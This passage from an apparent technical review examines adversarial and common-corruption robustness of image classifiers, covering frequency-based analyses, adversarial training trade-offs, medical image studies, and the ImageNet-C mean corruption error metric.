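Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used geometry to link attacks to one corruption, Gaussian noise. Take a clean image and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Suppose that the model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

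$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}=5.54$ from the original, so a 1% error rate at that distance implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer. An attacker's changes add up, while random changes mostly cancel out, as in the example with 10,000 weak features.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but there were exceptions. One ImageNet model labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error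 is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But a different attack found an error labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary were flat, an error that close would mean wrong labels for 38% of the noisy copies, so the boundary there is probably curved.

For any classifier, a theorem links the error rate on noisy copies of an image to the distance from those copies to the nearest error. If the classifier gets a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the copies wrong, then at least half of them lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an input it misclassifies, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

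This account is compatible with the feature explanation. It relates the distance of the errors to the error rate in noise, but does not explain why a model makes mistakes in noise, which could be because of fragile features. The account predicts that training against attacks should help with noise, and vice versa. Ford and colleagues found both effects on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, an adversarially trained model was less accurate than a standard one in Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%).

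Adversarial training can make a model more robust to attacks and noise but much less robust to fog and reduced contrast. In the heaviest fog, a standard CIFAR-10 model had 76.6% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 44.2%. With the strongest contrast reduction, the figures were 85.7% and 55.3%.

### The Fourier sensitivity test

Yin and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in the frequencies that each corruption changes. To find out which frequencies a model is sensitive to, they:

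1. Choose one frequency and make a striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ of $\ell_2$ norm 1 that contains only that frequency.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed strength $v$ and randomly add it to or subtract it from each colour channel of a test image $X$, which gives $X+rvU_{i,j}$ with $r=\pm1$.
3. Do this for many test images and record the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Colour the point $(i,j)$ on a grid according to that error rate, and repeat for every other frequency.

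The finished grid is a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at its centre. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 test images and stripes with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4. That is eight times the budget of 0.5 common in adversarial attacks, so the stripes are plainly visible, but they are not optimized against the model.

The standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise both made models much more robust at high frequencies, but slightly less robust at the lowest. A second test used random noise confined to a band of frequencies. When the band covered only the lowest frequencies, the standard model's error rate was less than half that of either other model.

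These maps suggest which corruptions should hurt which model. Yin and colleagues examined the frequencies of the average difference between corrupted and clean pictures. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, which makes it high-frequency compared with photographs. Blur removes fine detail, so it also changes mostly high frequencies. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change low frequencies.

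The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five strengths of each corruption. The last two models were trained and tested only on filtered images. The high-pass filter here removed only the lowest frequencies.

| Images | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
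| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by about 25 points and lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. Adversarial training had smaller effects in the same directions on noise and contrast, and nearly the same effect on fog. The low-pass filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses. It is the most informative comparison because it only removes high frequencies. On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

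The fog result is solid, but the contrast result is less certain, because Ford and colleagues' standard network had the same design and averaged 92.2% on contrast, ten points more than the one in the table. Brightness doesn't fit the pattern. It is about as low-frequency as a change can be, yet the adversarially trained model did almost as well on brightened images as on clean ones.

### Robust to which changes?

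We can adapt the definition of a robust feature to a random corruption $C$ by replacing the worst case with an average. A feature $f$ is then robust to $C$ if $\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(C(x))\,]$ stays well above zero. The same feature can be robust to one corruption but not to another.

Which of two features is more robust can depend on the corruption. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, the average brightness of the upper half helps a model recognise sky, and the difference between two neighbouring pixels helps it detect edges. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the average of the 512 upper pixels by only about 0.004, but it moves the difference by about 0.14. The average is therefore more robust to noise, but a smooth haze that raises it by 0.2 barely affects the difference.

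Therefore, no single list of robust features can work for every corruption. For example, the robust training set of Ilyas and colleagues keeps the features used by a network trained against small $\ell_2$ attacks. Some of those features may be useless in fog, and the set may leave out others that remain useful in it.

A corruption's frequencies do not fully define it either. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency stripes, as they had hoped, but worse on real fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard model. They suggested that a model can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry much of a photograph's content.

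Contrast is a simpler example of the same problem. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's mean $m$, so $C(x)=m+c\,(x-m)$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1. The change is a scaled copy of the picture, and counts as low-frequency only because photographs are mostly low-frequency. Every frequency band loses the same fraction of its strength. Noise training may hurt here because it teaches a model to ignore faint variation, and lowering the contrast makes the whole picture faint.

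Researchers have tried several ways to make models robust to corruptions at both ends of the frequency spectrum. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. Accuracy rose to 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, and fell on only one of the 15 corruptions, so the trade-off between the two ends of the spectrum is not inevitable.

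Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, trained two networks and averaged their predictions. The first specialised in high-frequency corruptions and trained on noise and blur, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring values in its first layer's output. The second trained on images with altered contrast. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, the penalty cut the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8% and worsened performance on fog, contrast and brightness. The second network was meant to offset these losses, and the pair did better on both clean and corrupted images.

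Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, trained models on images containing the same kind of stripes that the frequency test uses. They added the stripes to AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each picture. On CIFAR-10, stripes of strength 2 cut the average error over all frequencies from 28% to 9%, and the error for the worst single frequency from 83% to 15%. The heat map of these errors is supposed to explain how models perform on the standard corruptions, but the error on those corruptions fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. Soklaski and colleagues themselves asked how reliable the Fourier view of robustness is.

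### Does high frequency mean non-robust?

People hardly notice fine detail in images, but standard models are sensitive to it, so non-robust features might seem to be the same thing as high frequencies. The best-known evidence for this comes from *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which split CIFAR-10 test images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and showed each part to a trained network. For some images, the network correctly labeled the high-frequency part, which looks almost blank to a person, and mislabeled the low-frequency part, which looks like the original.

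They concluded that if the low-frequency copy $x_l$ looks the same to people but gets a different label from the model, then the model cannot be both accurate and robust on that image at any budget larger than the distance from $x$ to $x_l$. This is correct, but it does not show how common such images are.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of images, then tested them on ordinary images. With the split at a radius of 12 on the frequency grid, training on the low-frequency part gave 75.2% accuracy, and training on the high-frequency part gave 10.0%, no better than guessing. The 10.0% probably understates the information in fine detail, because that network's training images contained no low frequencies and the test images did. Yin and colleagues both trained and tested their ImageNet models on filtered images, and the models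 classified about half of them correctly.

Reducing a model's response to fine detail is not enough to make it robust. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, so they directly smoothed those of a standard network, which made it less sensitive to fine detail. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% accuracy under the attack and 70.7% on clean images.

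The strongest evidence against equating non-robust features with high frequencies comes from comparing datasets. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies of a perturbation most affect a model's output. For standard models, these were high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but low and middle ones on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet. The difference persisted with another network design and after they shrank the larger images, so it seems to come from the data. Claims that adversarial training makes models rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones are based largely on CIFAR-10 results.

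Maiya and colleagues also confined attacks to chosen frequencies. At each step, they transformed the gradient into frequencies, set the unwanted ones to zero and transformed the result back. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard model and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum but did not reverse the ranking of high- and low-frequency attacks.

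Maiya and colleagues reported one disagreement with Yin and colleagues, but the two groups' results are mostly consistent on this point. Maiya and colleagues found that training on low-frequency attacks protected a model against low-frequency attacks, and they took Yin and colleagues to have denied this. But the model that Yin and colleagues trained on artificial fog noise also became more robust to low-frequency stripes. It failed on real fog, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

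Attackers had already exploited low frequencies. Defences that remove noise from an image before classifying it mostly affect fine detail, so *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) searched only for low-frequency changes. It usually found imperceptible ones that fooled these defences, while an ordinary search consistently failed. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that the best defended ImageNet models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones. However, these attacks worked no better than ordinary ones against undefended models, and people could see the changes at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

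Low-frequency features can also be fragile under corruption. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. Even the lightest fog cut accuracy by up to 70%, while light blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images improved accuracy by up to 40% in fog and up to 10% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the gain on clean images was only 0.6%. In these tasks, high-frequency features are more dependable than low-frequency ones, the reverse of the usual assumption.

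Papers disagree about which corruptions count as high-frequency. Yin and colleagues include Gaussian blur because it removes fine detail, but *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) classes it as low-frequency. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) calls the frequency bands ill-defined and averages its results over four cut-offs.

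### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most of the early tests used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. Vision transformers instead divide the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies. However, its tests used adversarially trained models, and such training can itself shift attacks towards low frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also compared standard transformers. The one trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than the one trained on CIFAR-10, which agrees with Maiya and colleagues.

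CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, looks more like the early CIFAR-10 networks. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that an attack confined to low frequencies needed a perturbation budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a higher-frequency attack at 2/255. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that CLIP's first layer acts as a low-pass filter after adversarial fine-tuning.

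CLIP nevertheless depends strongly on low frequencies. When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest ones from pictures of the ground, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell sharply. A model can evidently depend on low frequencies and still be easiest to attack through higher ones. The same step raised accuracy for DINOv2, a large model trained on images without labels, by up to 1.5% on clean images and 4% on corrupted ones. Accuracy for its larger successor, DINOv3, barely changed at first.

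The original heat map is still in use. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applied it to a faster way of training DINOv2 that starts with coarse images. Errors fell at most frequencies, sharply near the centre of the map, but rose in a band of middle-to-high frequencies. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) used it to compare networks with most of their weights removed. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar test on two models that answer questions about pictures, adding equal amounts of noise in different frequency bands. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models were best at detecting faint patterns.

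### What adding or removing a frequency measures

Adding a pattern to an image measures how sensitive a model is to a frequency, not how much the model uses it. In a linear model with score $\sum_k w_k x_k$, where $x_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the image, adding an amount $v$ at frequency $k$ shifts the score by $v\,w_k$. On an ordinary image, the same frequency contributes $w_k x_k$. If a low and a high frequency have equal weights but photographs contain 100 times more of the low one, the heat map would show equal sensitivity to both, although the low frequency contributes 100 times as much to the score.

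Removing a frequency band comes closer to measuring whether a model uses it, but this test has its own problems. If two bands carry the same information, a model may stay accurate when either one is removed, so each will look unimportant. Filtered images are also unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall partly because they are unfamiliar. Maiya and colleagues add that the test is lopsided, because blocking low frequencies removes much of what identifies the object along with any fragile cue. Retraining on filtered images makes them familiar but produces a different model, whose accuracy shows what information the band contains, not whether the original model used it.

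Neither test shows that a preference for certain frequencies causes robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, starting with networks whose internal representations had been trained to resemble recordings from the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to attack. Across these networks and a set of controls, robustness rose with the share of attack energy in a middle frequency band that people depend on to recognise objects (rank correlation 0.98) and with the share in the lowest band (0.87).

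Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer each band by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. A preference for the middle band made networks less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. A preference for low frequencies helped a little, although it changed the networks' frequency profile far more than the brain recordings had. They suggest that such training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which features to extract from them, so the network may still rely on fragile features within the preferred band.

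## Standard and adversarially trained models compared on corrupted and clean images

Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features more directly than a preference for certain frequencies does, because relying on them increases the training loss. Many researchers therefore use an adversarially trained model as a stand-in for one that relies mainly on robust features. They test it on the same images as a standard model and attribute the difference in accuracy to non-robust features. If corruptions destroy the same features as attacks, the adversarially trained model should do worse than the standard model on clean images and better on corrupted ones.

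The stand-in is imperfect. In the worked example with two coordinates, the best rule under attack still gave the fragile coordinate some weight. In the toy networks of Elimadi, adversarial training dropped exactly the features that were built to be weak, which seems to support the design. But when all 100 features had the same strength, adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did, at each of the four rarity levels tested. So a feature that disappears under adversarial training is not necessarily non-robust.

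### Medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues applied the design to five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, labelled medical images. The datasets include tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST) and chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST). The researchers trained the same type of convolutional network in three ways on 32-by-32-pixel images.

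The first network had standard training. The second learned from attacked images with randomly chosen labels, so that mainly non-robust features predicted the label. The third used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much an attack $\delta$ changes the model's class probabilities $f(x)$, and $\beta$, here 5, weights this term. The attacks were limited to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 4/255.

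The networks that learned from non-robust features did far better than chance on clean test images. Their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Random labels may have let some robust cues leak into the training set, as they did on CIFAR-10, so these figures may overstate what non-robust features can do alone.

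Mouton and colleagues used corrupted versions of the test sets, with noise, blur, altered contrast, compression and other changes. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for two of the five sets.

| Test images | PathMNIST, standard | PathMNIST, adversarial | OctMNIST, standard | OctMNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.55 | 76.08 | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| Corrupted | 24.89 | 45.78 | 27.72 | 60.90 |
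| Attacked, 4/255 | under 0.1 | 57.45 | under 0.1 | 59.00 |

Both predictions hold. Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points, and on most of the sets it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The accuracy of the networks trained on non-robust features mostly fell to just above chance on corrupted images.

The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted X-rays and the network trained on non-robust features did well. Unless leakage explains that result, these X-rays contain features that a tiny attack can reverse but ordinary corruptions leave usable.

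The PathMNIST figures also show that a network that resists attacks does not necessarily resist corruptions. The adversarially trained network lost 19 points under the worst attack found within the perturbation limit and 30 points under corruptions, which were not designed to fool it. Many of its features survived a change of 4/255 but not the much larger changes that corruptions make.

Mouton and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested artificial corruptions, not images from another hospital or scanner. They did not train any network on altered images to prepare it for the corruptions, which might have narrowed the gap. They used only one type of network, and only to classify small two-dimensional images.

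### Photographs and the size of the budget

Adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images less reliably when the images are ordinary photographs. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with different $\ell_\infty$ budgets and averaged their accuracy over the 15 standard corruptions. A standard network scored 74.5%. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 gave only 73.8%.

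As the perturbation budget in adversarial training grows, accuracy on corrupted images eventually falls, which Kireev and colleagues attribute to the loss of clean accuracy. If corruption robustness came only from giving up non-robust features, a larger budget should help more, because it makes more features count as non-robust. The result is still compatible with the feature explanation, but it means that a single comparison can favour either the standard or the adversarially trained model, depending on the budget.

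On 100 ImageNet classes, even the best perturbation budget raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point, from 47.5% to 47.7% with $\ell_\infty$ training and to 48.4% with $\ell_2$ training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can make ImageNet models much worse on corruptions, especially fog and contrast, and that it also lowered accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used published robust models without adjusting the budget. That may explain the losses on ImageNet.

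Training on random noise can raise accuracy on corrupted images as much as ordinary adversarial training does. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy on corrupted images reached 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training with a tuned perturbation budget. The comparison favours noise training because the test corruptions include noise. Still, a gain on this test is weak evidence that a network no longer relies on the features an attacker would exploit.

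### What else adversarial training changes

The main weakness of the design is that adversarial training changes more than how much a model relies on robust or non-robust features, and those other changes can also affect accuracy.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared twenty adversarially trained models with standard ones on five datasets that separate objects from their surroundings. The adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds, and the effect was stronger after $\ell_2$ training than after $\ell_\infty$ training.

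Their theory explains why, using a linear rule that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$ with weights $w$. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ raises the squared error to

$$\big(|Y-w\cdot X|+\varepsilon\|w\|_q\big)^2,$$

where $\|w\|_q$ depends on the norm that limits the attack. For an $\ell_2$ attack it is the Euclidean length of the weights. Suppose that an object feature and a background feature nearly always rise and fall together. Putting a weight of 1 on the object gives a length of 1, while splitting it into two weights of 0.5 gives almost the same predictions and a length of only 0.71. The rule that also uses the background is therefore harder to attack.

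For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\|w\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 whether or not the weight is split, so splitting brings no benefit. But if the background feature varies three times as much as the object feature, a third of the weight has the same effect, and splitting lowers the sum to 0.67. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where $\ell_2$ training increased the use of background features in general, but $\ell_\infty$ training did so only when those features had a larger scale.

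A blue sky can meet the definition of a robust feature, because it predicts "airplane" and a small attack cannot remove it. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the feature explanation, but it makes gains on corrupted images harder to interpret. Noise leaves most of the background recognisable, so a model that uses more of the scene might do better on noisy photographs but worse when an object appears somewhere unusual. Moayeri and colleagues found weaker performance when the usual link between object and background was broken.

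Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that adversarially trained models are much less overconfident than standard ones, even on clean images. They also found that a network's activation functions and pooling layers (which merge neighbouring values) strongly affect confidence. Lower confidence does not by itself change which label a model ranks first, but it matters for studies that treat confidence as evidence about a model's features.

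Adversarial training also changes how networks represent features internally. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than expected from their reduced superposition (the overlap between features). They suspect that how features overlap matters, as well as how much. A robust model might then use much the same features as a standard one but store them with less harmful interference.

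A cleaner comparison would change only the training data. Researchers could train two networks the standard way, one on the robust dataset from Ilyas and colleagues and the other on the original images, then test both on corrupted images. The reconstructed images in the robust dataset have flaws of their own, but the adversarial training procedure could not explain a difference between these networks.

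### Clean images that only the robust model gets right

An adversarially trained model also does better than a standard one on some unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two ResNet-50 models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one standard and one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.

| Which model is correct | Images | Share |
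|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the standard model | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the robust model | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Zhang and colleagues define the jammed set as the 2,140 images that only the robust model labels correctly. They argue that non-robust cues in these images point to the wrong class and override better evidence. Across ten pairs of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models with different training budgets, such images made up 3.6% to 5.3% of the total.

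Some images like this must exist, because any feature that predicts the label imperfectly sometimes indicates the wrong label. It is much less certain that misleading features account for all of the jammed set, or even most of it.

The main evidence comes from a test with a low-pass filter. When Zhang and colleagues removed the high frequencies, the standard model's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the jammed set and fell from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both models had labelled correctly. They concluded that the filter had removed the misleading cues.

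However, the jammed set contains only images that the standard model gets wrong, so the model's accuracy on this set starts at 0% and can only stay there or rise. Accuracy can't improve on the images that both models label correctly, because it starts at 100%. The filter corrected about 680 jammed images and caused errors on about 4,900 of the images that both models had labeled correctly.

Interpreting this result requires a control group on which accuracy also starts at 0%. The obvious choice is the 9,787 images that both models misclassify, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how filtering affects them. That control would still be imperfect, because these images are probably harder, and fewer would be classified correctly after filtering whether or not they contained misleading cues.

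A better control would replace the robust model with a second standard one. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet several times, changing only random details such as the starting weights. Each network was about 76% accurate, but a second network gave different labels to 5.87% of the images that the first had classified correctly. The first was therefore right and the second wrong on about 4.5% of all images, a slightly larger group than the jammed set.

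The robust model also corrects the standard model's mistakes at about the rate expected of a second standard network. It was right on 17.9% of the images that the standard model got wrong, compared with an expected rate of about 18.6% for a second standard network, based on figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The robust model is less accurate overall, so matching this rate may reflect some real difference in its features. But comparing two standard networks could also produce a set of corrected images of this size.

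Images on which two training runs disagree are probably borderline, so a mild change of any kind could lead the network to label many of them correctly. If low-pass filtering also corrected about a third of the images that only a second standard network gets right, the recovery would not be evidence about non-robust features in particular. Zhang and colleagues' argument would be much stronger if filtering corrected far fewer of those images.

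Cropping raises the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues cut away the edges of the images and enlarged the rest, accuracy rose on the jammed set but fell on the images that only the standard model had labelled correctly. They suggest that many misleading cues lie near the border or in the object's surroundings. Painting over the outer 2% of each image produced a similar recovery.

But cropping can correct about three quarters of a standard model's ImageNet errors. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave a standard ResNet-50 up to 36 different crops of each image and counted the image as correct if any crop produced the right label. Accuracy rose from 75.75% to 94.46%, whereas 36 random guesses would succeed only 3.6% of the time. The test is generous, since someone who knows the answer picks the best crop. Zhang and colleagues' working definition of a jammed image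 is similarly generous, requiring only that some harmless transformation restores the correct label, so most of a standard model's mistakes might qualify.

Cropping away 2% of the edge moved 738 images out of the jammed set and 873 others into it. Zhang and colleagues infer that misleading cues disappear from some images and become effective in others. But images near the boundary would produce the same pattern without any such cues, since a slight change would move some of them across in each direction and leave the total about the same.

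The grafting test avoids the problem of starting at 0%. Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both models had labelled correctly. The standard model gave this hybrid the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Recombining a jammed image's own high and low frequencies preserved its wrong label 99.9% of the time, which confirms that splitting and rejoining an image does little damage.

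Zhang and colleagues conclude that a misleading cue works only when fine detail lines up with the coarse structure of the image it came from. Their result fits equally well with the fine detail having no strong cue for the wrong class. To tell these explanations apart, they could graft the high frequencies of correctly labelled images in the same way and count how often the correct label transfers. If it almost never does, the test cannot detect even genuine cues.

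The jammed sets also differ greatly between architectures. For most pairs, fewer than 15% of the images in either set were in both. Patterns in the data that mislead one network should often mislead others, as non-robust features do when attacks transfer. The low overlap fits better with borderline predictions or quirks of individual models, although changing the architecture also changes the robust model used for the comparison.

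On the jammed set, the standard ResNet-50 was more confident in its wrong answers (51.7% on average) than the robust model was in its right ones (46.4%). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of a dominant but brittle cue, but it may instead reflect the generally lower confidence that Grabinski and colleagues found in robust models. In the two vision transformers tested, the robust model was more confident.

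### Robust pathways inside a network

It is also possible to look for corruption-robust features without an adversarially trained model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compare a network's internal values for a clean image and for a corrupted copy. A pathway is the part of the network that leads from the image to one unit in a chosen layer, and the unit's output $z$ is the feature. If corruption $h$ turns image $x$ into $h(x)$ and changes the output to $\hat z$, the distortion is

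$$D=\frac{\|z-\hat z\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}.$$

A feature is robust to that corruption if $D$ is below a threshold $\gamma$, and a pathway is robust if its average $D$ over many images is below $\gamma$. This definition is specific to a corruption, which makes sense because noise and fog affect models so differently. But it doesn't require a robust feature to predict the class, as the definition from Ilyas and colleagues does. A unit that always produced the same number would count as perfectly robust even though it would be useless for classification.

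In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from layer to layer under all 15 standard corruptions. Yang and colleagues ranked the first layer's pathways by distortion, kept either the more robust or the less robust half, and set the other half to zero. After they refitted the final classifier on clean images, corruption reduced accuracy less in the network that kept the more robust half. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of two separately trained models, because both versions come from the same network. However, a smaller drop from clean to corrupted accuracy can also result from lower clean accuracy.

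Their training method builds on this result:

1. During the first few epochs, compare the first layer's outputs for clean images and for copies with altered contrast and added noise. Save the version of the layer with the best score, which rewards similar outputs and later epochs.
2. Keep the most stable half of the saved filters and discard the rest.
3. Fill the gaps with altered copies of the filters that remain, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing their weights.
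4. Put these filters back, fix their weights, and train the rest of the network as usual.

The gains are modest but consistent. For ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images rose from 32.9% to 34.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.6%. In a separate test with eight random seeds, every network beat the 32.9% baseline, scoring from 34.2% to 37.6%. In tests of segmentation, which labels every pixel, the largest gain on corrupted images was 6.3 points on street scenes, with a loss of 2 points on clean street scenes.

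The method helped less in real bad weather. Yang and colleagues tested six segmentation models on street scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow and at night. One improved by 3.8 points and another by 1.6, but the average scores of the other four changed by at most 0.3 points in either direction. In a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe, the method reduced errors on noise but increased them on fog, snow and brightness.

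Most of the improvement also probably does not come from selecting robust pathways. For ResNet-18, selection alone raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.6 points, and the altered copies accounted for the rest of the 1.9-point gain. In a separate comparison, the kind of alteration hardly mattered. Accuracy was 35.5% with random uniform noise added to the weights of the selected filters and 35.6% with the flips and shuffles. Making the altered copies from a random half of the filters would show whether the method needs robust pathways at all.

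## Benchmark scores: what mean corruption error measures and hides

Researchers who report that one image model is more robust to corruptions than another usually mean that it scores better on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built this benchmark by applying their 15 corruptions, at all five strengths, to the ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 altered versions of each photograph. They discourage training on these corruptions and provide four extra types, such as speckle noise and spattered mud, for tuning a method before the final test.

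The table lists the 15 corruptions. The numbers in brackets are percentage error rates, averaged over the five strengths, for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (88.6), shot (89.4), impulse (92.3) |
| Blur | Defocus (82.0), frosted glass (82.6), motion (78.6), zoom (79.8) |
| Weather | Snow (86.7), frost (82.7), fog (81.9), brightness (56.5) |
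| Digital | Contrast (85.3), elastic stretching (64.6), pixelation (71.8), JPEG compression (60.7) |

### From error rates to a single score

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet mislabels nine in ten images with impulse noise but fewer than six in ten brightened ones. To put all the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each one by AlexNet's error on the same one. If $\bar E_c(f)$ is the share of images with corruption $c$ that model $f$ gets wrong, averaged over the five strengths, the model's corruption error is

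$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a smaller benchmark has only two corruptions, noise and fog. AlexNet mislabels 90% of the noisy images and 80% of the foggy ones, and two newer models have the errors shown here.

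| | AlexNet | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on noisy images (%) | 90 | 45 | 72 |
| Error on foggy images (%) | 80 | 64 | 40 |
| Corruption error, noise | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Corruption error, fog | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Mean corruption error | 100 | 65 | 65 |

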